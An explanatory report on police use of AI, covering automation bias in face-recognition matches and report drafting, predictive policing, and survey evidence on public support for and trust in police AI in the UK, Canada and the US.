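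Some arrests on these lists did not result from a software error and might have happened without the software, so the lists may overstate the harm it added. The Post counts Jason Vernau, whom Miami police arrested over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been there that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The police relied too heavily on the bank's clip, and would have made the same mistake if a teller had recognised him. Mistaken witnesses misled police long before face recognition, and figure in 986 American exonerations since 1989.

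Courts have not had to settle most of these questions, because cities have paid to end the lawsuits. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints pointed to another man, and the township paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. Indiana has since put a similar rule into law.

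Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). A drop this large must prevent some false matches. It probably also prevents some correct ones, but an unsolved burglary does not lead to a lawsuit that would reveal the missed match.

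### How a stated match changes what people see

Experiments, unlike case files, can show whether a detective would have found two faces less alike without the software's output. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, psychologists at Towson University showed 149 members of the public a surveillance picture of a robber beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

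| Score shown beside the face | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 |
| 90 | 3.58 |
| 84 | 3.20 |

Participants thought the same faces looked more like the robber when they had a higher score. About 74% of participants said one of the three men was the robber, when the right answer was "none of them". Nobody did this task without scores, so we can't tell how many would have picked an innocent man anyway.

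In a second task, the candidates came with random biographical details instead. Participants rated a man as looking more like the culprit if his details included convictions for similar crimes, and they picked him most often. Systems that show a candidate's arrest record beside his face could have the same effect on a detective. These results call for caution because participants seem to have paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just seen.

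Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In 2012, Dror and colleagues shuffled a fingerprint system's lists of possible matches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in machines. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some of which were shown with an earlier decision about whether they were the same person. The decision influenced the ratings equally whether volunteers were told it came from a computer or a human. This is a problem for procedures like New York's, in which colleagues review an investigator's choice, because their agreement is not independent if they know whom the investigator chose. Barragan, Howard and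 colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger influence when the people pictured wore masks, as the attacker in Gatlin's case did.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) measured both kinds of reliance error. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After a pair disappeared, participants said whether it showed one person or two, saw a simulated system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them truthfully that the system would be right on 92.3% of the pairs (72 of 78).

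The advice made participants more accurate at every speed, and helped most when they had the least time. But when the system was wrong, they over-relied on it, giving up correct judgements, and their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. They also under-relied on the system when it was right. Anyone who accepted all 72 of its correct answers would have scored at least 92.3%, but the average participant scored lower. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, describe the same two faults in their earlier experiments.

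Participants in this experiment would have done better if they had copied the system every time, but that does not mean a detective should. Half of the pairs showed the same person, and participants knew how accurate the system was. A detective looks at faces that software has picked from a huge gallery because they resemble the suspect, who may not be among them. The detective also does not know how often the system is right. A policing researcher told The Washington Post that nobody has independently tested the software's accuracy in the way police use it.

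### Alerts in the street

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when it finds a likely match. An officer then has moments to decide whether to stop someone. The results on time pressure suggest that this officer will rely on the software more than an investigator who can study a photograph for hours. But the officer can also ask the person for identification on the spot. If the officer genuinely checks it, a false alert delays an innocent person for a few minutes rather than putting them in jail for months.

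Measuring reliance in the street requires recording more than arrests. Suppose a system produces 40 alerts, officers dismiss 15 and stop 25 people, and 10 of those stopped turn out to be on the watchlist. The other 15 stops were mistaken, and they show how often officers acted on wrong advice. Nobody learns how many of the 15 dismissed alerts were correct, because officers didn't stop those people. This is the selective labels problem again, but here it hides under-reliance.

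### Police reports drafted by software

Some police forces now use a language model to draft an officer's report from body camera recordings. The officer must correct the model's errors and add what the microphone could not pick up, such as a gesture or the smell of alcohol. In Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), an opinion article by two Canadian academics in Police Professional, points out that anyone would notice this error, but asks whether they would notice the unremarkable details that a model might also invent.

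Departments buy these tools mainly to save time. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) reports that two randomized studies did not find the large time savings that early adopters describe. Officers in those studies still had a favourable view of how much time they saved. A police chief who asks officers whether the software saves time could therefore get a wrong answer.

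The lack of a time saving may not be a problem if officers spent less time typing and more time checking the draft against the recording. But they might equally have spent the extra time rewording the draft without checking its facts. Time measurements can't show which they did or whether the reports were accurate. Researchers would have to compare the signed reports with the video to assess accuracy.

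A trial may take place months or years after the incident, and the police report is often a key source. Suppose an officer asks Martin Cole whether he was near the burgled shop, and the camera records a bystander saying "yes". The AI draft attributes the answer to Cole, and the officer signs it at the end of a shift. A year later, the officer rereads the report before testifying and sincerely remembers Cole admitting he was there. Cole's lawyer finds that the testimony matches the report, although both repeat the same mistake. An officer who wrote a few notes before opening the draft would have a separate record, and the lawyer could ask to see the video. The example is speculative, but the experiments on anchoring make it a reasonable guess about memory.

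### Crime forecasts and officers' own judgement

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether explaining a forecast helps people decide when to trust it. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public, who chose among possible crime hotspots on a map and could also use an officer's diary notes and police intelligence. Some saw only the software's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both.

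The combined explanation raised the retired officers' trust in the software without improving their decisions. No type of explanation helped either group judge when to trust the software. Explanations could therefore worsen over-reliance if greater trust eventually leads officers to follow more bad forecasts. But only 12 officers took part, about three for each of the four versions, which is far too few to say how police in general would respond. The researchers recruited retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the EU's AI Act was under discussion.

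The participants often showed confirmation bias, favouring information that fit what they already believed. Mehrotra and colleagues also cite a study by Selten and colleagues, which found that police officers trust and follow AI recommendations that agree with their professional intuition. This selective adherence can look like either over-reliance or resistance. An officer who already suspects a neighbourhood will accept a forecast that sends patrols there and may dismiss one that does not. If the intuition is wrong, the software increases the officer's confidence without correcting the mistake.

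*Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing* (2026), an experiment with written scenarios, examines officers' attitudes rather than what they do with a particular forecast or match. What Kennedy and colleagues' participants said about algorithms often didn't match what they did, and some of these participants had worked in law enforcement.

Many departments have little AI output to rely on or ignore. At a recent American police accreditation conference, the National Policing Institute polled an audience of 217. In that poll, 38% said their agency was using AI, 32% said it was testing or evaluating it, and 20% said it was not using it. People who attend such a session are probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, so the share using AI among all agencies could be lower. An officer whose department has no AI tool isn't showing algorithm aversion,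 so low use is poor evidence that police resist good advice. The face-matching experiments are better evidence because they recorded people rejecting correct answers.

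## Opinion surveys on police use of AI

Most people never see how a detective checks a face match, so pollsters ask about police AI in general or about uses that can be described in a few sentences. The answers vary widely between surveys. In CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), 61% of respondents from across the UK supported police use of AI, while the Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) found 33% support in London.

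### Support, acceptance, trust and legitimacy

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and noted that researchers often use terms like "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI. That definition suits a chatbot better than a police tool, because people do not choose to be candidates in a face search. In policing, acceptance is better understood as willingness to let the police use the tool.

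The questions below illustrate five attitudes that the word "trust" can cover.

| Attitude | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Support for a tool | Do you support or oppose the police using AI? |
| Acceptance of a use | Is it acceptable for police to run face recognition on a shop's pictures of a thief? |
| Trust in the technology | Would you trust the software to pick out the right person? |
| Trust in the police | How confident are you that your local police will do the right thing? |
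| Legitimacy | Should people do what a police officer tells them even if they disagree? |

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to its power and should be obeyed. Someone can think the police are bad at using computers and still feel a duty to obey them. Polls about police AI rarely measure legitimacy. The closest result in the London poll is that 65% agreed there is no excuse to break the law, but that is a view about the law, not the police.

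A person can accept a tool without trusting it. Someone might accept the face search in Martin Cole's case because the detective must find other evidence before an arrest, but still doubt that software can recognise a face in a burglary video. Pool, Indulska and colleagues, in *Accepted but not trusted*, report this pattern in Queensland, Australia, where most people accept data-driven and AI-assisted police tools but far fewer trust the technology. One of the five authors manages data services for the Queensland police, although a police force would be unlikely to want a finding of low trust.

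Similarly, 61.3% of CENTRIC's respondents supported police use of AI, but only 36.0% trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing. At least a quarter of all respondents therefore supported police AI without trusting it to decide alone.

### The UK consultation

CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over online between April and June 2025. Of these, 61.3% supported police use of AI, 19.1% opposed it and 19.6% were neutral. 64.0% said AI enhances the police's capabilities, 12.4% said it undermines them, and the rest expected no effect.

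About 68% of respondents thought AI would make the police more effective at solving crimes, but only 47% thought it would improve their own safety. 37% expected AI to improve the protection of fundamental rights, while 28.5% expected it to weaken that protection. The most common worry was that police would "pass the blame to AI if something goes wrong".

Support was also lower when respondents would have to give something up. About 40% were unwilling to provide their personal information to train police AI, and 29% were unsure. That leaves roughly 31% who were willing, about half the share who supported police use of AI.

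CENTRIC then described 32 uses of AI and asked about acceptance, trust and oversight for each. Acceptance was highest, at 62.4%, for identifying people who sexually exploit children, and 58.0% accepted AI that identifies possible terrorists at the border. Only 29.3% accepted automated decisions about suspects and prisoners, and 27.4% accepted an AI system that answers emergency calls and decides whether to send officers. Trust was highest, at 54.5%, for a system that buys police uniforms, presumably because its mistakes would not harm anyone.

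Several scenarios involved face recognition. In one, smart cameras scan faces to find an adult whom a restaurant's cameras filmed with a child at risk of exploitation. In another, police use the technology to look for a shoplifter who took goods worth less than £100. The scenarios differ in the crime, the purpose and how many faces the police scan. If people prefer one scenario, we can't tell which of these differences explains the preference. Asking whether the public "accepts face recognition" also makes little sense without giving a purpose.

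### General and specific questions in London

The research company Public First ran the London poll, which the Police Foundation, a British think tank, published in June 2026. When asked about the police using AI "generally", 33% of Londoners supported it and 40% opposed it. But at least 60% supported each specific use the pollsters described, except predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judicial decisions and replacing staff. None of those three uses had majority support.

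The Police Foundation suggests that people worry more about AI in the abstract than about practical examples of it. This may be true of the London questions, but CENTRIC's results do not fit it as a general rule. In CENTRIC's survey, support for police AI in general was about as high as acceptance of the most popular scenario, and more than twice as high as acceptance of the least popular. A specific description can make people more or less favourable, depending on what it describes.

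Some of the London questions described a benefit and made the alternative unattractive. In one, 64% chose the police using more AI to process information quickly, and 23% chose slower processing. The result might have been different if the faster option had also meant more mistakes. By contrast, in many of CENTRIC's scenarios, an AI system made a decision that people may want a human to make.

The surveys covered different places and asked different questions, so they do not show that British support for police AI fell from 61% to 33% in a year. The published London results also omit the interview dates and the number of respondents, so readers cannot work out how uncertain the figures are for small groups such as Green voters.

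### Canada

*Divergent Perspectives* (Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,014 Canadian adults conducted from 5 to 21 May 2025. The researchers recruited extra Black and Indigenous respondents because an ordinary national sample would have included too few to compare. Overall, 47% supported police use of AI, 19% opposed it, 28% were neutral and the rest didn't know.

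| Group | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 90 | 62% | 12% |
| Black | 193 | 60% | 15% |
| Asian | 122 | 50% | 13% |
| Other racialised groups | 122 | 50% | 13% |
| White | 1,323 | 46% | 20% |
| Indigenous | 164 | 29% | 27% |

The overall figures are averages of the raw sample, so the extra Black and Indigenous respondents count for more than their share of the population. This has little effect on overall support because one group's support was well above average and the other's was well below. The gap between those two groups is far too large to be due to chance, although the figure for South Asian respondents has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

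Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to support police AI, but also more likely to be concerned or very concerned that it would unfairly target minorities (51% compared with 45%). Samuels-Wortley and colleagues suggest that some Black Canadians may hope technology will make police treatment more consistent, though the survey did not test this explanation. If they are right, these respondents may support AI partly because they distrust officers' discretion, and high support would be weak evidence that people trust the police.

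Respondents also rated their concern about five uses of AI. The next table shows the share who were "concerned" or "very concerned" about each.

| Police use of AI | All | Black | Indigenous | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks such as writing reports | 29% | 36% | 36% | 26% |
| Monitoring public spaces and identifying suspects | 30% | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| Finding patterns in data, as plate readers do | 27% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
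| Predicting where crime will occur | 30% | 39% | 32% | 27% |
| Predicting which individuals will commit crime | 41% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

In the Canadian totals, concern was nearly the same for the first four uses of AI and jumped only for predictions about individuals, which also lacked majority support in London. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues instead describe concern as rising when AI moves from office work to decisions about people. A bail risk score is also a prediction about an individual, but the Canadian question was about police focusing resources on people before any crime.

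Surprisingly, people worried as much about software that writes reports as about software that monitors public spaces. The researchers suggest that low trust in the police could make even office software look like surveillance. Respondents who knew little about any of the tools may also have given similar answers to each question.

### American polls on number plate cameras

The Canadian survey counted automatic licence plate reading as AI. In the United States, this technology became a subject of intense public argument in 2026, much of it about Flock, a company whose cameras record passing vehicles so that police can search for them later. Journalists reported that officers had misused the system and had searched it for women who travelled for abortions.

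Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 10 to 14 September 2026. Opponents of police use of Flock cameras outnumbered supporters by 23 percentage points, and 17% were unsure, which implies that about 53% were opposed and 30% in favour. Other polls on these cameras produced very different results. CivicScience, a polling company, found more supporters than opponents. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 20,000 Americans, and 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* describes a survey of 1,000 adults by Hanwha Vision America, a camera manufacturer.

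| Poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | About 30% | About 53% |
| YouGov, in Slashdot | 38% | 46% |
| CivicScience | 43% | 36% |
| Hanwha Vision, in 98.3 FM The Word | 78% | Not reported |

Hanwha, a camera maker, found much higher support than the other surveys, but its commercial interest may not be the main reason. Nearly half of the supporters in its survey would support the cameras only with strict rules and oversight. Excluding that group, support would be about 40%, close to the YouGov and CivicScience figures. When a survey offers no conditional answer, people with that view could reasonably answer either "support" or "oppose".

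In a survey by the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, 88.3% of respondents accepted the use of automated licence plate readers to find missing or abducted children, but only 17.7% accepted their use to monitor protests. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reports that 54% of respondents to the same survey opposed the cameras, while nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% opposed plate readers but wanted to keep existing ones. These respondents might dislike the cameras but worry about losing them, or expect better rules to fix the problem. A city council could reach opposite conclusions about what the public wants, depending on which figure it cites.

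### Who supports police AI

In *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, Guler, Kula and Boke analysed answers from 583 people in three northeastern US states. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and can combine answers to related questions into one measure of an attitude. Their model divides attitudes to AI into what people think about it, how they feel about it and how they are inclined to act towards it.

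People supported police use of AI more if they had warmer feelings about AI, were more inclined to use or engage with it, knew more about it, had more confidence in law enforcement or favoured police funding. Neither their thoughts about AI nor their media use predicted support once the model accounted for the other factors. Guler and colleagues conclude that addressing people's emotions may work better than giving them information alone. That doesn't follow from a survey taken at one point in time, and the finding that knowledge of AI predicted support gives some reason to doubt it.

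In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a conference paper based on a survey of 952 people, politics mattered most to whether people supported police use of AI. Conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen police tools in the survey. People who used AI more often were also more supportive. Members of racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of predictive policing and face recognition, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for politics and other factors.

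The Canadian results suggest one reason to be careful with that last finding. A single "minority" category can make race look unimportant when groups within it disagree. In Canada, 49% of respondents who were not white supported police AI, compared with 46% of white respondents, but support was 60% among Black respondents and 29% among Indigenous respondents.

Young people were more opposed than older people in both Britain and America. In London, 52% of those aged 18 to 24 opposed police use of AI in general and 27% supported it, while 43% of those over 65 supported it. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 67.6% of people aged 25 to 34 opposed plate readers, compared with 40.6% of those 65 and over. Young people are usually more comfortable with new technology, so their opposition probably has more to do with the police or surveillance. In London they were also more likely than average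 to say the police have too much power.

Attitudes vary by party, but not along a simple left-right divide. In London, trust in the Metropolitan Police was highest among Labour (62%) and Conservative voters (60%), lower among Reform voters (41%) and lowest among Green voters (31%). In America, CivicScience found that 59% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats supported plate readers, but Navigator Research found that majorities of both parties were concerned about Flock cameras.

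### Why these correlations do not show causes

A city campaign to raise confidence in the police might not increase support for police AI, because the link Guler and colleagues found between the two could reflect political leaning. In an invented survey of 100 conservatives and 100 liberals, 80 of the conservatives and 40 of the liberals have confidence in the police. Support for police AI is 60% among conservatives and 30% among liberals, whether or not they have confidence in the police. People with confidence in the police are then more likely to support police AI only because more of them are conservative.

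| | Confident in the police | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who support police AI | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Liberals who support police AI | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 |
| **Everyone who supports police AI** | **60 of 120 (50%)** | **30 of 80 (37.5%)** |

Confident people are 12.5 percentage points more likely to support police AI, but raising someone's confidence would not change their support. A researcher who recorded politics could discover this by comparing people with the same politics. The researcher could not make the same comparison for a cause the questionnaire left out, such as a frightening burglary or an unfair traffic stop.

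Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who like police AI may gain confidence in a force that uses it. Enthusiasts may know more about AI because they read more about it, in which case teaching sceptics about AI would not turn them into supporters. Feelings about AI and support for police AI may also be so similar that one predicts the other almost by definition.

If unfair police stops make some Black Americans more liberal, and liberals are less supportive of police AI, then race affects support partly through politics. Comparing only people with the same politics would remove that part of the effect. Race may therefore still affect support, even though the racial difference in *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* disappears when more factors are accounted for.

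In the UK consultation, CENTRIC compared nations and regions and found no direct connection between trust in the police and support for police AI. The comparison could miss even a strong link among individuals, because the four nations hardly differed in trust, which ranged from 56.0% in Wales to 59.3% in Northern Ireland. Survey experiments, which randomly vary what respondents read, are better suited to finding causes.

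### Opinions about unfamiliar tools

Many respondents had heard little or nothing about police use of AI before they were surveyed. In Canada, 43% had heard "nothing at all" and another 26% "very little". Only 5% of white and Indigenous respondents had heard "a lot", compared with 24% of Black respondents. Opinions formed while answering a questionnaire may change after news of a wrongful arrest, though people who have never heard of a tool can still have firm views about the police or privacy.

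American opinion of Flock cameras turned negative within about a year. Slashdot reports that most respondents to an earlier YouGov survey had favoured the cameras. By September 2026, when 61% of Navigator Research's respondents had heard about them, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters. People had learned mostly about scandals involving the cameras, so the change doesn't show that understanding how the system works leads people to oppose it.

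When respondents know little about AI, most of what they know can come from the survey's own description. Before asking for opinions, Samuels-Wortley and colleagues told respondents that AI meant "smart computer programs" that help solve problems, and that it may help police prevent and investigate crimes. The definition mentioned no errors or risks. They later told respondents that some people think AI will cost the police more than it saves, and asked whether they would support adopting and maintaining it. Support was 36%, compared with 47% on the general question. The survey did not randomly assign respondents to one version or the other, so the different wording and the questions in between may explain some of the drop.

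Descriptions can also be slanted against the technology. In Navigator Research's poll, 55% agreed with a statement that the fight against crime does not justify "constant surveillance" of the whole population or gathering data on millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Many supporters of plate readers could agree with that statement but deny that it describes the cameras.

Questions that only ask whether people support or oppose police use of AI also leave out their reasons. *Safety, privacy, or both* identified five perspectives on police AI among 43 people in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany. It used Q methodology, in which participants typically rank statements by how much they agree with them, and researchers look for people with similar rankings. This method can reveal viewpoints that a poll misses, but a study of 43 people cannot show how common each one is.

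### Volunteers and sponsors

CENTRIC recruited its respondents through Qualtrics, a company that finds participants for online surveys, and *Who Trusts the Algorithm?* used a similar service called Prolific. People who regularly answer online surveys may use AI more than other people do. Since frequent AI users were more supportive of police AI, such surveys could overstate public support.

A large sample does not correct this. If CENTRIC's 10,114 respondents had been chosen randomly, its estimate of 61.3% would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. But suppose one person in five would never join an online panel, and only 40% of those people support police AI. Even if the panel represented everyone else perfectly, true support would be 57%.

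The UK sample also overrepresented young people. Those aged 18 to 24 made up 19% of it, about twice their share of the population, and CENTRIC's public report mentions no weighting to correct for this. If young people across the UK are as sceptical as young Londoners, this would lower the estimate of support. The two biases could partly cancel out, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they do.

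Sponsors can influence a poll through the questions they choose and the results they put in the headline. LVT, which sells surveillance equipment, published *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces*. The survey also found that 67% of Americans want data on unsuspicious vehicles deleted within 30 days, and only 16% support keeping it indefinitely. The finding on deletion deserves more weight than the headline because a deletion limit would restrict how LVT's customers use their cameras.

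Other sponsors have less obvious interests. Navigator Research publishes advice on political messages. CENTRIC develops accountability tools for police, and its consultation concluded that police need stronger accountability. Police Magazine's *National Police Survey Reveals How Americans View Policing Today* (2026) carries a press release from ReputationUs, a firm that helps police agencies manage their reputations. The firm found that 61% of Americans have "a great deal" or "a lot" of confidence in their local police to do the right thing, and it recommended better communication, a service it sells. These interests are a reason to read the original questions before relying on the conclusions, though they don't make the numbers false.

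### The oversight people ask for

Few people want to ban police AI altogether. In London, 6% of respondents wanted a ban, and 56% wanted AI only to assist officers, with important decisions left to humans. Another 19% wanted the police to use AI extensively, including for operational decisions. In the UK consultation, 54.9% trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, while 36.0% trusted AI to decide alone.

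In CENTRIC's survey, 75.5% of respondents wanted a mandatory accountability process before police deploy an AI system, and fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability. Respondents also wanted an independent body to monitor uses they accepted. 62.1% expected strong independent oversight of a tool that checks whether images of child abuse are AI-generated, and 36.7% expected it even for a system that buys uniforms.

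CENTRIC asked how much trust each of five measures would give people.

| Measure | Considerable or very high trust | Slight or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accountability | 40.0% | Less than 40.0% |
| Close monitoring | 38.5% | Less than 38.5% |
| Enforced changes after harm | 33.4% | 35.2% |
| Compensation and redress | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| Explaining and justifying the AI's use | 30.4% | 39.0% |

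Explanations ranked last among the measures CENTRIC asked about, which is a problem for police forces that hope to gain trust by describing how their software works. Even the most popular measure gave only 40% of people considerable trust. CENTRIC asked about each measure separately, so the figures don't show how much trust a combination would produce.

At least 72% of Canadian respondents rated police transparency and federal regulation as important or very important, and 61% said the same of public input. Only about 25% were confident or very confident that Canadian police were taking the necessary steps to use AI transparently and ethically. However, it is easy to agree that transparency is important, and respondents were not asked in these questions whether they would accept slower investigations or higher taxes in exchange.

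In the National Policing Institute's survey, 41.8% of respondents chose independent external audits as the safeguard that would most raise their confidence in plate readers. When asked about their police department adopting the safeguards they had picked, 57.5% said their support would increase. Respondents may be wrong, though, about how their opinions would change.

Public demand for human control leaves unclear how officers should check a match. A rule that AI may only assist officers would have permitted Christopher Gatlin's arrest, because detectives made every decision in his case after the software returned his photograph. The London poll's options did not distinguish between an officer who looks for independent evidence and one who simply approves the match.

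## Survey experiments on what changes public trust

Survey experiments can test whether the police would lose public trust by handing a decision to software. Most of the experiments below vary one or more details in a short story about the police, such as how an officer reached a decision, and then measure readers' trust.

### One decision, two descriptions

Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people into two equal groups. Both groups read that an inspector sent extra officers to a street with many burglaries. One group reads that the inspector relied on experience, and the other reads that the inspector relied on an algorithm. Everyone rates their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. The average rating is 3.4 in the experience group and 3.1 in the algorithm group.

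The gap of 0.3 estimates how much the algorithm's involvement lowers confidence on average. Because readers are assigned to the groups at random, differences in politics or age are unlikely to explain a large gap. The average doesn't show how individual readers' answers changed, however. The same gap could appear if 30 people gave one point less than they otherwise would have, or if 40 gave one point less and 10 gave one point more.

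The experiment also can't show whether the readers' trust is deserved, because neither group learns how often the inspector or the algorithm is right.

### An officer's judgement or an algorithm's

*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment conducted with 642 people in the UK on 16 November 2020. A few months earlier, an algorithm had lowered almost 40% of English A-level exam results, and a public outcry had forced officials to withdraw its grades. Participants may therefore have been unusually wary of algorithms.

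Each participant read one of eight versions of a story, which combined three factors:

- **The decision:** A sergeant stopped and searched some suspicious men, or an inspector sent extra officers to a crime hotspot, which left fewer officers elsewhere.
- **Its basis:** The officer relied on personal knowledge and experience, or on a new algorithm.
- **Its result:** In the successful versions, the search turned up items that could be used in a crime, or crime in the hotspot fell by 16%. In the others, the search found nothing or crime stayed the same.

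A named officer made the decision in every version, including those with an algorithm. The experiment therefore compares two ways for an officer to decide and does not test decisions made by an algorithm alone.

Participants rated how trustworthy and how fair the decision was, and how much they supported police use of algorithms in general. The researchers converted the answers into scores, with 0 as about the average for all participants.

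| Average score | Officer's own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trust in the hotspot decision | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Fairness of the stop and search | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fairness of the hotspot decision | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Support for police algorithms, after the stop and search | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| Support for police algorithms, after the hotspot decision | 0.10 | 0.09 |

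Participants trusted decisions less when the officer used an algorithm, but only in the hotspot story. The gap there was 0.60, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary between people). In the stop-and-search story, the algorithm made no difference to trust.

Hobson and colleagues write in their abstract that people saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair. Across both stories combined, however, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm seemed less fair in the hotspot story and, if anything, slightly fairer in the stop-and-search story. The researchers suggest that many British people know about racial disparities in stop and search, and may welcome software as a check on biased officers. This explanation is a guess, because the stories also differ in the officer's rank, the number of people affected and the disadvantage to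 other areas.

Whether the officer's decision succeeded affected trust more than whether the officer relied on an algorithm. Success raised trust by 0.46 on average, while relying on the algorithm lowered it by 0.31. Success raised trust by 0.48 when the officer relied on judgement and by 0.44 when the officer relied on the algorithm, so failure did not damage trust more when an algorithm was involved. The researchers had expected that it would, because readers can give an officer credit for good intentions.

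The outcome of one search is a poor guide to whether a tool works, because police can have good grounds for a search and find nothing, or find something incriminating by chance.

### Whether one example changes general support

People who read about an algorithm trusted the decision in the story less than people who read about an officer's own judgement, but they were more supportive of police algorithms in general. Hobson and colleagues conclude that exposure to a successful example can make the technology more acceptable.

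The table suggests a narrower conclusion. Three of the four groups had almost the same level of support, about 0.10. Support was −0.28 in the fourth group, which read about a sergeant who searched people on his own judgement. It isn't clear why that story lowered support for algorithms. In the hotspot scenario, reading about an algorithm made no difference. The researchers also gave the officer groups a short summary of the technology before asking about it, so the experiment did not compare people who had heard of police algorithms with people who had not.

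A cleaner comparison includes only people who read about an algorithm. Their support was 0.22 when the story ended in success and −0.03 when it ended in failure, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. One success story can therefore raise support a little, at least for a few minutes.

The researchers then estimated how much of this gap was explained by trust in the decision. Success raised trust by 0.55 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.38 more support. Multiplying the two gives 0.21, and the same calculation for fairness (0.26 × 0.28) gives 0.07. Together, trust and fairness account for the whole gap. But only the story's ending was randomly assigned. Someone who already liked AI might have rated both the decision and the technology highly, which would make trust look more influential than it was.

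Hobson and colleagues describe trust as a mental shortcut that people use to judge unfamiliar technology. They measured trust in the decision in the story. Their analysis leaves out how much participants trusted the police beforehand, so it can't show whether existing trust changes how people react to an algorithm.

### The sheriff or the FBI

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, kept the technology the same and varied the agency that would use it. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The researchers varied three factors:

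- **Closeness:** The agency was the reader's local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- **Target:** The tool would predict where crime was likely, or review cases to detect misconduct by officers.
- **Capacity:** In half of the versions, the agency said it did not yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

Every version also mentioned that critics thought such tools might make errors and violate privacy without reducing crime. Participants answered four questions on five-point scales.

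| Question | Increase for the sheriff over the FBI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Would you trust the agency to use the tool responsibly? | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Would you pay more tax to help fund it? | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Would you share personal data to make it more accurate? | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Do you support the plan? | 0.07 | 0.06 |

An increase of 0.27 is equivalent to 27 of every 100 readers answering one point higher while the rest answer the same. Support rose only from 2.76 to 2.84, a difference that chance could explain, and both averages lean slightly toward opposition. People can evidently trust one agency more than another with a tool while remaining lukewarm about the tool itself.

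Schiff and colleagues attribute the effect to closeness, since a sheriff knows the community and meets its residents. But sheriffs also differ from the FBI in other ways, such as being mostly Republican. And because the agencies used AI in every version of the experiment, respondents may have trusted the sheriff more in general.

The agency's capacity had no detectable effect on any answer. This is surprising, because an agency that admits it lacks the expertise to use a tool is more likely to misuse it. Perhaps readers did not connect expertise with errors. Or opposite effects may have cancelled out, if some readers thought less of the agency's competence and others thought more of its honesty. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

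Whom the software targeted made no difference on average either, although acceptance varied widely between uses in CENTRIC's poll. The results may differ because people in the poll rated several uses in a row and could compare them, whereas each person in the experiment read about only one. CENTRIC's list also included decisions made without a human, which may matter more to people than whom the software targets.

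### Party and race

Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff with the tool 0.09 points less than the FBI. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more. The average difference of 0.27 points therefore describes neither party well. Schiff and colleagues collected these answers before the FBI searched Donald Trump's home in August 2022, and they suspect that the search widened the partisan gap. The gap may have changed again since Trump returned to office.

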